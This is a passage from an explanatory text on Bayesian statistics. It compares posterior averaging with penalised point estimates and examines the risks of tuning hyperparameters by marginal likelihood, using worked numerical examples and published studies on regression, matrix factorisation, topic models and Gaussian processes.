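The University of Edinburgh notes are therefore right that averaging fits no parameters, but, as Yao points out, this does not make scores on the training data trustworthy. This matters most to analysts who choose between models or combine their forecasts. Clarke and Yao warn that choosing a model by its score on its own training data may amount to overfitting, since the data are used twice. In the table, the training-data score favours the hierarchical model, while the leave-one-out score favours the simpler one.

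## How much protection comes from the prior and how much from averaging

The sampled model that beat the penalised fits on Netflix ratings in 2008 also had a more flexible prior. Its advantage might have come from the prior rather than the averaging, in which case a fit with an equally good penalty would have predicted just as well. In linear regression with normal noise of known variance, such a fit does make equally good point predictions.

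### Ridge regression gives the same curve as averaging

Let the noise variance be σ², and give each coefficient an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance ρ. The posterior density of the coefficients w is the likelihood times the prior, rescaled, so it is proportional to

exp{ −(1/2σ²) [ Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)² + (σ²/ρ) Σ wⱼ² ] }.

Ridge regression with penalty strength λ = σ²/ρ minimises the expression in square brackets, so its estimate is the peak of the posterior, or MAP estimate. That expression is quadratic in w, so the posterior is normal and its peak is also its mean. The prediction at an input x is xᵀw, which is linear in w, so its average over the posterior is xᵀ times the mean of w. Averaging predictions over the posterior therefore gives exactly the ridge curve.

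*Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models* (2026) states that a single ridge fit matches the centre of the Bayesian forecast for any number of observations and coefficients. This includes the University of Edinburgh's example of a ninth-order polynomial fitted to five data points.

As ρ grows, the penalty vanishes and the prior becomes flat. The posterior mean is then the least-squares estimate, as *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) also shows. In the earlier least-squares example with 20 observations, ten coefficients would therefore still predict worse than five after averaging with a flat prior. For point predictions in this model, all the protection against overfitting comes from the prior.

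### What averaging adds away from the data

Averaging does change the width of the forecast. The width depends on the *leverage* of the input, h, which measures how uncertain the fitted value is there. If X is the table of inputs, with one row per observation, then

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

and the least-squares prediction at x has variance σ²h. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that h lies between 0 and 1 for every input in the data. A new input can have a higher leverage if it is far from the others. For example, suppose an analyst fits a straight line to ten observations whose inputs are one unit apart. The leverage is 0.1 at the centre, 1 at a distance of about 8.6 units from the centre, and 5 at about 20 units.

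The fitted model forecasts a new outcome with variance σ², as if the fitted line were the true one. Averaging over a flat prior gives the same centre but a variance of σ²(1 + h). (*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the corresponding sum for a normal prior.) To compare the two, let the true mean be μ and let the forecast have mean m and variance s². The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth is

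log(s/σ) + [σ² + (m − μ)²]/(2s²) − ½.

Over repeated data sets, (m − μ)² averages σ²h. The fitted model has s² = σ², so the expression averages h/2. With s² = σ²(1 + h), the middle term averages ½ and cancels the last term, so the expression averages ½ log(1 + h).

| Leverage h | Divergence, fitted | Divergence, averaged | New outcomes inside the fitted model's 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 94% |
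| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 83% |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 58% |

With h = 1/n, these formulas reduce to the earlier ones for a normal mean. The average leverage within the data is p/n, so averaging helps little at typical inputs unless data are scarce. It helps more at unusual inputs. At h = 5, the averaged forecast is wide enough only if the relationship is still a straight line that far out, because the extra width allows only for error in the coefficients.

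An analyst can widen the forecast without Bayesian methods. The standard prediction interval for regression uses the same variance, σ²(1 + h), as the flat-prior averaged forecast. *Predictive densities for multivariate normal models based on extended models* (2022) shows that a plug-in forecast can match that averaged forecast exactly if its variance can be chosen as well as its mean.

### Comparing the two gains

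Another normal example compares the protection from the prior with the protection from averaging. Suppose we measure an unknown mean once, with noise variance 1, and want to forecast a second measurement. The unknown mean comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ρ. With the right penalty, the estimate is the first measurement times ρ/(ρ + 1), and its expected squared error is v = ρ/(ρ + 1). The expected divergence is v/2 if the forecast treats this estimate as exact and ½ log(1 + v) if it averages over the posterior.

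| ρ | Neither | Averaging only (flat prior) | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The penalty provides almost all of the gain when the true mean is usually small compared with the noise, but if the mean varies widely, the penalty helps little and averaging provides most of the gain. The two gains overlap because a good prior reduces the uncertainty that averaging accounts for. The table also assumes that the analyst knows ρ.

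A flat prior is rarely the best one to average over. George and colleagues recount Komaki's 2001 proof that, with three or more unknown normal means, averaging over a suitable prior that favours values near a chosen point gives better forecasts than averaging over a flat prior, whatever the true means are. The improvement is largest when the true means are close to that point and shrinks towards zero the further they are from it.

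### When the point predictions differ

The equivalence with ridge regression holds only when the prediction is linear in the unknown parameters and the posterior's mean is at its peak. Many models don't meet both conditions.

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by computing a weighted sum η of the inputs and turning it into the probability 1/(1 + e^−η). This curve flattens near 0 and 1, so when the predicted probability is high but η is uncertain, values below the centre of η's distribution lower the probability more than values above the centre raise it. For example, if the posterior for η is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, plugging in the mean gives a probability of 95%, but averaging the probabilities gives about 87%. Averaging over a normal posterior always moves such predictions towards one half, even under a flat prior.

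After the coin lands heads twice, the skewed posterior density 3θ² peaks at θ = 1 but has a mean of 3/4. The peak also depends on the scale. If we write the same posterior in terms of the log odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), the density gains a factor of θ(1 − θ) and its peak moves to θ = 3/4. The averaged forecast is 3/4 on either scale. A penalised fit can therefore match this average, but only if the analyst picks the right scale or penalty.

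Matrix factorisation multiplies unknowns together. Take one user with a number u, one film with a number v, and a rating R that equals uv plus noise with variance 1/2. Both numbers have normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The MAP estimate minimises

½(u² + v²) + (R − uv)².

For a given positive product t = uv, the smallest possible value of ½(u² + v²) is t, so the MAP estimate minimises t + (R − t)². This gives t = R − ½, or zero if R is below one half. The MAP prediction is therefore zero for a rating half a star above average (R = ½) and 1.5 for a rating two stars above average (R = 2). Averaging uv over the posterior gives about 0.19 and 1.3. Compared with the average, the MAP prediction is too low when the evidence is weak and too high when it is strong, and no single penalty strength corrects both errors.

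*An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) describes a method that moderates forecasts without a prior. For each possible outcome, the analyst adds that outcome to the data, refits the model, and records the probability the refitted model gives it. The forecast is these probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. After two heads, adding a third head gives heads a probability of 1, and adding a tail gives tails a probability of 1/3. The rescaled forecast for heads is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4, which is the rule of succession again. In logistic regression, the method needs two refits for each forecast but no posterior sampling.

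### A controlled comparison on heart-attack patients

The cleanest recent evidence comes from *Progression to the mean*, where Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) used the same prior for the fitted and the averaged predictions. They repeatedly drew small samples from data on 40,830 heart-attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted logistic regressions with seven predictors to these samples and tested them on the remaining patients. One set of predictions used the parameter values at the peak of the posterior, and the other averaged the predicted risks over a normal approximation to the posterior.

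The main score was *net benefit*, which rises with each patient a model correctly selects for treatment and falls with each unnecessary treatment. The table gives the improvement in net benefit over the better of treating everyone and treating no one, relative to the death rate, when doctors treat patients with a predicted risk of at least 5%.

| Prior on the coefficients | Fitted, 250 patients | Averaged, 250 patients | Fitted, 1,000 patients | Averaged, 1,000 patients |
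|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.192 | 0.223 | 0.260 | 0.263 |
| Jeffreys | 0.216 | 0.222 | 0.262 | 0.263 |
| Log-F, a fixed mild penalty | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.262 | 0.264 |
| Normal, width learned from the data | 0.202 | 0.210 | 0.260 | 0.262 |

With 250 patients, averaging over a flat prior did better than any of the penalised fits, and averaging over the log-F prior did best. But at a treatment threshold of 10%, the Jeffreys and log-F fits beat averaging over a flat prior. Ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty scored 0.194 at the 5% threshold, barely better than no penalty, which shows how hard it is to tune a penalty on about 17 deaths. With 1,000 patients, the choice of method hardly mattered.

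Sadatsafavi and Riley also express the gain as extra patients. At the 5% threshold, an unpenalised fit would need about 369 patients to match the averaged predictions from 250, and 1,216 to match those from 1,000.

Averaging sometimes did worse than plugging in the fitted parameters. In simulated data with few events per predictor, it lowered net benefit under all four priors when the treatment threshold was high. In small samples of the heart-attack data, averaging over a flat prior gave a larger mean squared error than plugging them in. This is probably because averaging moves every predicted risk towards one half. When deaths are rare, this raises most predictions, so the predicted number of deaths is too high. Unpenalised logistic regression, by contrast, predicts exactly the number of deaths in the data it was fitted to.

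The choice of prior can change a single patient's predicted risk more than averaging does. Sadatsafavi and Riley describe a 61-year-old whose fitted risk was 3.2% with a flat prior and 4.4% with the normal prior. Averaging added 0.4 percentage points with either prior.

### Film ratings with better-tuned fits

A tuned model's error depends on how carefully it was tuned. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) reran matrix factorisation on MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings. Earlier papers had reported errors of 0.8256 and 0.803 for essentially the same penalised model, and 0.8197 for the sampled one. With a careful setup, the errors fell to 0.7720 for the penalised model and 0.7633 for the sampled one, both with 512 dimensions. The setup made a difference of around 0.05, several times the 0.009 gap between the two methods.

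The remaining gap is the most that averaging could have contributed, because the penalised fit still had room to improve. Rendle and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and two learning rates at 64 dimensions, then used the best pair for all model sizes. They expect that a more elaborate search, with separate settings for users and films, would lower the error further. The sampler needed no penalty strength or learning rate, so part of its advantage is convenience.

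The penalised model also kept improving as the number of dimensions grew from 16 to 512, unlike the 2008 penalised fit. So a suitable penalty can also protect a large model from overfitting.

In the 2008 comparison on the Netflix data, the best penalised fit had an error of 0.9170 and the best sampled model 0.8954. Competitors gradually lowered the error of plain matrix factorisation to 0.8998 and then 0.8985, so better tuning seems to remove most of the gap. The scores come from the same hidden ratings, but the training data may differ, because competitors could also train on Netflix's validation set before submitting predictions. Rendle and colleagues put the typical gain from doing so at about 0.007.

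The 2008 models with 30 dimensions scored slightly worse on the hidden ratings than on the validation set, which suggests that Salakhutdinov and Mnih had not added the validation set to their training data. If the later competitors did add it, the true advantage of sampling would be nearer 0.010 than 0.003. Either figure is less than half the original gap of 0.022. Results from random splits of the Netflix data are not comparable with these, because the official hidden set contains each user's latest ratings and gives more weight to users who have rated few films.

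Other comparisons report larger gains. Ahn, Korattikara and colleagues (2015), in *Large-Scale Distributed Bayesian Matrix Factorization using Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, found that sampling reduced the error compared with a fit by gradient descent by 4.1% on Netflix, 1.8% on Yahoo's music ratings and 1.1% on MovieLens. The fitted scores have varied a lot with the setup, so the strength of the baseline may explain much of the difference.

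### Smoothing in topic models

For topic models, fitting and averaging differ largely in a constant added to word counts. Asuncion and colleagues compared the formulas that several algorithms use for latent Dirichlet allocation. If a topic has N copies of a word and the prior acts like η imaginary copies, the posterior mean uses N + η, whereas the MAP estimate uses N + η − 1. Variational Bayes, a common approximation to the posterior, behaves roughly as if it used N + η − ½. The same offsets apply to the topic counts in each document, with α in place of η.

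Giving every algorithm the same η and α therefore gives them different amounts of smoothing. With both set to 0.1, as in some earlier comparisons, variational Bayes did substantially worse than the others. Asuncion and colleagues then chose the settings for each algorithm separately on validation documents, trying values up to 1 and shifting the range up by 1 for the MAP estimate. On seven text collections of 979 to 19,500 documents each, the differences in perplexity largely disappeared. The tuned algorithms also performed equally well when their topics were used to classify newsgroup posts.

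This is good evidence that a well-chosen penalty can replace one kind of averaging. But the Gibbs sampler in these comparisons used only one sample of the topic assignments, so the main experiment left out the averaging over many draws that produced the film model's forecasts. In a separate test on one collection of 3,000 documents, Asuncion and colleagues averaged the predictions from ten samples, each from a separate run, and the perplexity fell substantially. Averaging several solutions from one of the deterministic algorithms also lowered the perplexity, but by less.

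## Whether hyperparameters can safely be tuned

The topic models that predicted equally well after careful smoothing still had hyperparameters tuned on validation documents. Most Bayesian work involves some tuning of this kind. Cross-validation becomes impractical with more than a few hyperparameters, since five with ten candidate values each make 100,000 combinations. The usual alternative is to choose the values that maximise the marginal likelihood.

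### The marginal likelihood of ten tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. A fair coin gives the observed sequence a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098. The best-fitting probability of heads, 0.6, gives it 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or 0.00119. The fair coin can never give the tosses a higher probability than the best fit does, because 0.5 is one of the values considered in the fit.

Averaging θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ over a uniform prior instead gives 6! 4!/11!, or 0.00043. The fair coin now beats the coin of unknown bias by 2.3 to 1, without any explicit penalty for the extra parameter. The uniform prior puts much of its weight on values such as 0.1 and 0.95, which make six heads in ten tosses very unlikely and so lower the average.

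The same number is the product of ten forecasts, each made before its toss. The first toss gets a probability of 1/2, and the rule of succession gives the probabilities for the rest. The numerators multiply to 6! 4! and the denominators to 2 × 3 × … × 11 = 11!. No toss affects its own forecast, so the marginal likelihood avoids the gap that Yao found in scores on old data.

The ratio of the averaged probability to the best-fitting one, here 0.36, is the *Occam factor*, named after the principle that simple explanations are preferable. The area under the likelihood curve equals that of a rectangle as high as the peak and 0.36 wide, so a uniform prior of width W that covers the whole curve gives an Occam factor of 0.36/W. The table shows the effect of the prior's width for several uniform priors and the same ten tosses.

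| Values of θ that the prior allows | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.00098 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.00094 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.00076 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.00043 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.00112 |

The University of Edinburgh notes illustrate the same point with dice. Suppose someone rolls a 5 using one of two dice, a ten-sided one or a million-sided one. If both were equally likely to be used, the ten-sided die is now 100,000 times as probable.

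A probability of heads must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the penalty for a wide prior, but an unknown mean has no such bounds. Widening its prior from 100 units to 1,000 divides the marginal likelihood by about ten but hardly changes the forecasts after a few observations. A comparison between two models can therefore depend on a prior width that barely affects either model's predictions.

The interval from 0.5 to 0.7, in the last row of the table, beats the fair coin, but only someone who had seen the tosses would have picked it. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, David MacKay used the marginal likelihood, which he called the *evidence*, to compare different priors and sets of basis functions. Such comparisons are fair as long as the analyst did not design the candidates around the data.

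### Why tuning everything at once fails

To get a marginal likelihood, the analyst must average over the latent variables for each setting of the hyperparameters. It is tempting to skip the average and tune both together. MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, gives an example that shows what goes wrong. Someone measures a property of four widgets, with noise of variance 1, and gets 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The true values w come from a normal prior with mean zero and an unknown standard deviation τ. Apart from constants, and with a uniform prior on τ, the joint density of the data and all the unknowns is

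τ⁻⁴ × exp(−Σ wⱼ²/(2τ²)) × exp(−Σ (dⱼ − wⱼ)²/2),

where dⱼ is the measurement of widget j. Now set every w to zero. The middle factor becomes 1 and the last one stays at e^−18.08, which is tiny but fixed. The first factor grows without limit as τ shrinks, so the joint density does too. Stan's *Regression Models*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used program for Bayesian computation, describes this as the fundamental problem with maximum likelihood in hierarchical models. The "best" setting makes all the group effects equal, whatever the data.

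| Spread τ | Joint density, effects tuned | Marginal likelihood, effects averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14,000 | 0.000000014 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.000000014 |
| 0.1 | 0.00017 | 0.000000016 |
| 1 | 0.00012 | 0.00003 |
| 2.8 | 0.0021 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |

Averaging over the w's removes the problem. As with the weights on the balance, each integral over a w multiplies the density by the width of that widget's plausible range. This width is proportional to τ/√(1 + τ²), which cancels the factor of 1/τ. The resulting density is highest at τ² = 8.04, the average squared measurement minus the noise variance. The joint density still has an infinite peak, but the peak contains almost no probability. The posterior probability that τ is below 0.1 is about one in four million.

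A posterior can have a mean even when its density has no maximum. In a simpler case from Stan's *Posteriors with unbounded densities*, nine successes in nine trials with a certain weak prior make the posterior density infinite at θ = 1, but the posterior mean is exactly 0.95.

The joint density also has a lower, sensible peak near τ = 2.6, and an optimiser that starts close to it may stop there. This helps to explain why Salakhutdinov and Mnih could report that joint tuning had worked in practice, although they considered it poorly grounded and easy to break. One can show that, in this model, the sensible peak exists only if the average squared measurement is more than four times the noise variance. Below that threshold, an optimiser drives τ to zero from any starting point.

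Standard software avoids this problem by averaging over the parameters before tuning τ. Bob Carpenter (2017), in *Hierarchical Bayesian model and constrained optimization in RStan*, a discussion among Stan users, gives the problem as the reason lme4, a popular package for hierarchical regression, maximises the marginal likelihood. That can still produce an estimate of exactly zero. If the four measurements had been 0.5, −0.5, 0.8 and −0.8, their average square would be below the noise variance, and the best τ would be 0. Stan's manual recommends a gamma prior on τ whose density is proportional to τ near zero. This prevents the zero estimate after averaging, but it does not fix joint tuning of four widgets, because it cancels only one of the four factors of 1/τ.

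### MacKay's two procedures

An analyst who can't average over both the parameters w and the hyperparameter τ can average over one and optimise the other. The *evidence framework* averages over w, tunes τ to maximise the marginal likelihood, and forecasts from the posterior for w at that τ. Others, including Wray Buntine and Andreas Weigend, had proposed the reverse, which MacKay calls the *MAP method*. It averages over τ first, which gives a prior on w alone, then finds the peak of the resulting posterior and uses a normal distribution around that peak for the error bars.

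The MAP method is attractive because it averages over τ exactly, and the analyst can work out that average once and reuse it for every data set. The evidence framework uses a single value of τ instead, which the analyst must recompute for each data set.

MacKay compared them on the widgets, using a prior that was flat in log τ for τ between 0.1 and 10. He then added four unmeasured widgets, which should not change the results because they provide no information.

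| Widgets | Procedure | Spread τ | Estimates for the readings 3.2 and 2.8 | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 measured | Average over w, tune τ | 2.8 | 2.8 and 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 measured | Average over τ, tune w | 2.6 | 2.8 and 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 measured, 4 not | Average over w, tune τ | 2.8 | 2.8 and 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 measured, 4 not | Average over τ, tune w | 0.11 | 0.040 and 0.035 | 0.11 |

In the last row, a widget that measured 3.2 with a noise of 1 gets an estimate of 0.04, give or take 0.11. The four extra widgets brought four more factors of 1/τ, and the peak at zero overtook the sensible one. Averaging over τ does not remove that peak, because a prior that is flat on the logarithm of τ becomes proportional to

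1/(Σ wⱼ²)^(k/2)

for k widgets, and this is infinite when every w is zero. The estimate stopped just short of zero only because MacKay's prior excluded spreads below 0.1.

The two procedures also divide the sum of the squared estimates by different numbers to get τ². The MAP method divides by k, the total number of widgets. The evidence framework divides by the effective number of parameters, to which an unmeasured widget contributes nothing. That number is 3.6 for the four measured widgets, and it stays 3.6 when the unmeasured ones are added.

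MacKay's general explanation is that the peak of a distribution in many dimensions is a poor guide to where the probability lies, because so much of the volume is far from the peak. In a normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1, the density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a distance of 31.6, yet 90% of the probability lies in a thin shell at about that distance. Models usually have many parameters and few hyperparameters, so MacKay advises averaging over as many unknowns as possible and tuning the few that remain.

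For tuning to be safe, the marginal likelihood should have one sharp maximum, which MacKay expects when the model suits the data and the signal is not too weak. The uncertainty in the logarithm of the prior precision, 1/τ², is roughly √(2/γ), where γ is the effective number of well-determined parameters. When γ is 100, the uncertainty is 0.14, so tuning determines the precision to within about 15%. MacKay thought that even a γ of three is often enough, because forecasts tend not to be sensitive to the larger errors that result.

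Three or four is enough for the widgets already measured, but too few to predict a new one well. With τ tuned to 2.84, the predicted chance that a new widget lies more than 5.6 from zero is 5%. Averaging over τ under MacKay's prior raises this to about 11%. When the conditions fail, MacKay suggests keeping τ as an explicit unknown and integrating over it last, rather than using the MAP method.

### When there are too many hyperparameters

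Tuning two hyperparameters for a single latent variable can produce the same forecast as maximum likelihood. Suppose we put a beta prior on a coin's probability of heads, θ, and tune both a and b by marginal likelihood. After six heads in ten tosses, the marginal likelihood is the average of θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ over the prior, so it can't exceed that function's peak of 0.00119. It approaches the peak as the prior concentrates at 0.6. Tuning therefore sends a and b towards infinity in the ratio 6 to 4, the Occam factor rises to 1, and the forecast becomes the maximum likelihood forecast. After two heads in two tosses, the method predicts heads with certainty, even though it averages over θ.

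In the jar of a hundred coins, the same two hyperparameters have to suit every coin, so they cannot fit the chance results of any single coin. Whether tuning is safe depends on how many well-determined latent variables there are for each hyperparameter. The gradient of the marginal likelihood lets an analyst optimise many control parameters at once, which MacKay elsewhere counted as an advantage, but this does not make the result safe.

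Many of the recent disputes concern *Gaussian processes*. These are priors on functions under which the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A formula called the *kernel* gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and it usually falls as the inputs move apart. A *lengthscale* sets how quickly it falls. With one lengthscale per input and an overall scale, a problem with d inputs has d + 1 kernel hyperparameters (*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025)). For outcomes y, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

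−½ log |C| − ½ yᵀC⁻¹y,

where C is the covariance matrix of the outcomes, including noise. People often call the first term a complexity penalty and the second a measure of fit.

Suppose two outcomes each have variance 1 and their correlation is r. The determinant |C| is then 1 − r², so the penalty shrinks as r approaches 1. If the outcomes are 1 and 1, moving r from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the marginal likelihood by nearly 12. If they are 1 and −1, the same change makes it practically zero. A kernel with one lengthscale gives all pairs of inputs at the same distance the same correlation, so it can't raise the correlation for pairs whose outcomes agree without also raising it for equally distant pairs whose outcomes disagree. A kernel with thousands of adjustable numbers can be tuned to place inputs close together whenever their outcomes happen to agree.

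### An experiment with learned kernels

*Deep kernel learning* gives the kernel this freedom. A neural network transforms the inputs before an ordinary kernel compares them, and the analyst tunes the network's weights by marginal likelihood as if they were hyperparameters. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) began by trying it on 200 points with a single input, using a network with over 5,000 weights. The fitted curve was jagged, erratic outside the range of the data, and worse than the curve from a plain network with the same structure.

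They then predicted people's ages from photographs of faces, with 20,000 images for training and about 3,700 for testing. With this much data, they had to use a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. They also varied the batch size, the number of images used in each training step. Small batches make the steps noisier, which tends to limit overfitting. In the table, errors are in standard deviations of age, and the log score is the average per test image (higher is better).

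| Method | Bound on log marginal likelihood, per image | Test error | Test log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, tuned | – | 0.40 | −48.7 |
| Learned kernel, tuned, batches of 100 | 1.03 | 0.38 | −4.7 |
| Learned kernel, tuned, batches of 200 | 1.43 | 0.34 | −10.4 |
| Plain network, weights sampled | – | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Learned kernel, weights sampled | – | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Doubling the batch size let the optimiser push the bound higher, but the test log score fell from −4.7 to −10.4. The typical test error improved slightly, so the score fell because of overconfidence. Both tuned kernels had an error of only 0.04 on the training images. These are averages of three runs, and the log scores vary a good deal between runs (standard errors of 1.4 and 2.9). However, the learned kernel also got worse with larger batches when Ober and colleagues added altered copies of the images.

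Sampling the weights cut the test error by more than half and made the log score positive. The Gaussian process contributed little to this improvement, since the plain network gained even more from sampling and ended almost level with the learned kernel. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where the sampled kernel had a log score of −1.11 against −1.13 for the kernel tuned with small batches, and its accuracy was 78% against 79%. The sampler adds noise to ordinary training steps, so it only approximates a full average.

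Ober and colleagues explained the overfitting with a proof that, when the kernel has an adjustable overall scale, the fit term always equals −N/2 at the optimum for N observations. Only the penalty then differs between kernels, and a kernel can reduce it by correlating all the data points. Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who invented the method, disagree. In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025), they show that the best scale itself depends on the data and the other hyperparameters, so the penalty still includes a measure of fit. They say that if Ober's argument were right, standard kernels would also learn enormous lengthscales and fit nearly straight lines, which they don't.

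The algebra in the reply is correct, and it corrects the claim that fit drops out. The reply is weaker against the experiment, because a standard kernel has few lengthscales and so lacks the freedom that Ober and colleagues blame. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can be out of line with predictive accuracy, and that a fully Bayesian treatment could help, though it takes much more computation. They also mention a *conditional* marginal likelihood, which scores only the forecasts of later observations, because a wide prior makes the first forecasts poor. But they still regard the ordinary marginal likelihood as a useful objective, and note that variational autoencoders, a family of generative models, successfully tune millions of weights by a bound on it. So tuning many weights doesn't always fail, but the marginal likelihood can't be relied on to show when it does.

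### Sampling the hyperparameters too

Tuning can go wrong even with only a few hyperparameters. Lalchand, Burt and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters*, show that with sparse or noisy data the marginal likelihood may have a long flat ridge or no clear maximum, so the tuned value depends on where the optimiser starts. More data do not always help. For Brownian motion, a kind of rough random curve, doubling the vertical scale and quadrupling the lengthscale gives exactly the same distribution of curves, so no observations can distinguish the two settings. Averaging over the settings along the ridge avoids choosing one of them arbitrarily.

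Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, ran 3,170 simulations on engineering problems and conclude that Gaussian processes are less robust to overfitting than people presume. They attribute this to scarce data, unsuitable kernels and optimisers that stop at poor local maxima, which especially affects the noise estimate. But careful tuning, with hyperparameters on a logarithmic scale, gave very accurate models. In their experience, models tuned by leave-one-out scores usually predicted worse than models tuned by marginal likelihood. For ordinary kernels, then, much of the problem comes from the optimisation, and sampling is only one remedy.

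The case for sampling is stronger when the kernel is flexible. *BARK* (2025) builds its kernel from decision trees and samples the trees, on the grounds that a single tuned set tends to overfit and leaves out the uncertainty about the trees. The main obstacle to sampling has been computing the determinant of a matrix with one row per observation for each new setting of the hyperparameters. Kielstra and Lindsey's *A gradient-based and determinant-free framework for fully Bayesian Gaussian process regression* (2024) presents a sampler that avoids the determinant and handles many hyperparameters and large matrices.

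Sampling the hyperparameters requires choosing priors for them, and an analyst often has little to base that choice on. In *Influence of Prior Distributions on Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Inference* (2025), several priors gave similar predictions, but the sampler failed to converge with a beta prior. The sampler's step size also mattered.

Current practice often follows MacKay's division. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026) samples the latent function and tunes the hyperparameters by marginal likelihood. With the same hyperparameters, the sampled forecasts scored 0.12 better in log probability than forecasts from a normal approximation around the peak. For versions with a neural network inside the kernel, the method also holds out a small validation set and stops tuning early.

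## What happens when the model or the prior is wrong

Sampling the hyperparameters removes one source of overfitting, but it still relies on a chosen model and prior, and Aitchison's theorem assumes that both are right. In the blog post *Rasmussen and Williams never said that Gaussian processes resolve the problem*, Gelman explains that Bayesian inference avoids overfitting by design if we judge it by its average performance over problems drawn from the prior. It can overfit or underfit if the actual problems come from another distribution.

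### Priors that do not match the problems

Suppose an analyst measures each of many unknown means once, with noise variance 1, and uses a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior mean is half the measurement. If the squares of the true means average V, the expected squared error is 1/4 from the noise plus V/4 from the shrinkage.

| Average squared true mean, V | Guess zero | Posterior mean | Raw measurement |
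|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.75 | 1 |

The prior is right in the middle row, and averaging predicts best there. The posterior mean overfits in the first row, where a model with no parameters predicts better, and underfits in the last row, where the raw averages do. It beats both alternatives whenever V is between 1/3 and 3, so this prior can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and still be useful. More data also reduce the harm from a wrong prior. With 100 measurements of each mean, the posterior mean's error at V = 10 is only about 8% higher than that of the raw averages.

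It is easy to get a prior wrong without noticing. Neal wanted a prior for lines separating two classes of points, with the line's distance from the origin distributed uniformly between 0 and 3. Neal first drew the line's closest point to the origin uniformly from a disc of radius 3. Under that prior, the chance that the line passes within 0.5 of the origin is (0.5/3)², or about 3%, whereas Neal had intended about 17%. Neal found the mistake by plotting lines drawn from the prior, and corrected it by drawing the distance itself uniformly.

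### A guarantee that does not need a true model

Part of the Bayesian guarantee survives even if the model is wrong. Suppose the prior gives a probability w to one particular parameter setting θ̃. The marginal likelihood is an average over all settings, so it is at least w times the likelihood of θ̃. Taking logarithms gives

−log p(data) ≤ −log p(data | θ̃) + log(1/w).

As with the ten coin tosses, the left side is the total log loss of the successive averaged forecasts. This total therefore exceeds the log loss of θ̃ by at most log(1/w), whatever process produced the data. If w is one in a thousand, the excess is at most 6.9, whether there are ten observations or a million.

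With continuous parameters, no single setting has positive probability, and the total extra log loss from averaging, compared with using the best setting, grows slowly with the number of observations, n. It is roughly (k/2) log n, where k is the number of parameters in the smallest model that contains the best setting. For six parameters and 100 observations, it is about 14.

The bound applies only to the log loss of the averaged forecast. An analyst may instead care about squared error, or about whether the posterior has found a good regression curve. For a single linear regression with normal noise, the setting with the lowest expected log loss also has the lowest expected squared error. For an average of many regressions, a lower expected log loss need not mean a lower expected squared error.

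### A regression in which half the points have no noise

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes an experiment in which achieving one of the two goals does not guarantee achieving the other. The models predict an outcome from the first p of up to 50 inputs, with an intercept and normal noise whose variance is the same for every observation. Each coefficient has a normal prior centred on zero, with the same variance as the noise, and the noise variance has its own vague prior.

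The analyst does not choose p but averages over all its values from 0 to 50. The prior weight of each value is proportional to

1 / [(p + 2) (log(p + 2))²],

which gives about 56% to the model with no inputs and less than 0.1% to the model with all 50. A uniform prior on p made no visible difference.

They drew the inputs independently from a standard normal distribution and set the outcome to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. In one version the noise variance was always 1/40, so the model was right. In the other, each observation had a 50% chance of being an "easy" point, with every input and the outcome exactly zero. Otherwise it was an ordinary point, but with a noise variance of 1/20.

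The second version breaks only the assumption of constant noise. The model still contains the true regression function. The setting closest to the truth uses four inputs, the correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two types of point. The easy points lie exactly on the true function.

When the model was right, Bayesian averaging did very well, and allowing 100 inputs instead of 50 made almost no difference. When the noise varied, the posterior moved to larger and larger models as observations arrived. Up to about 100 observations, the squared error was about three times that of the best available setting. The forecasts were also overconfident, since the actual squared error exceeded the error the posterior predicted.

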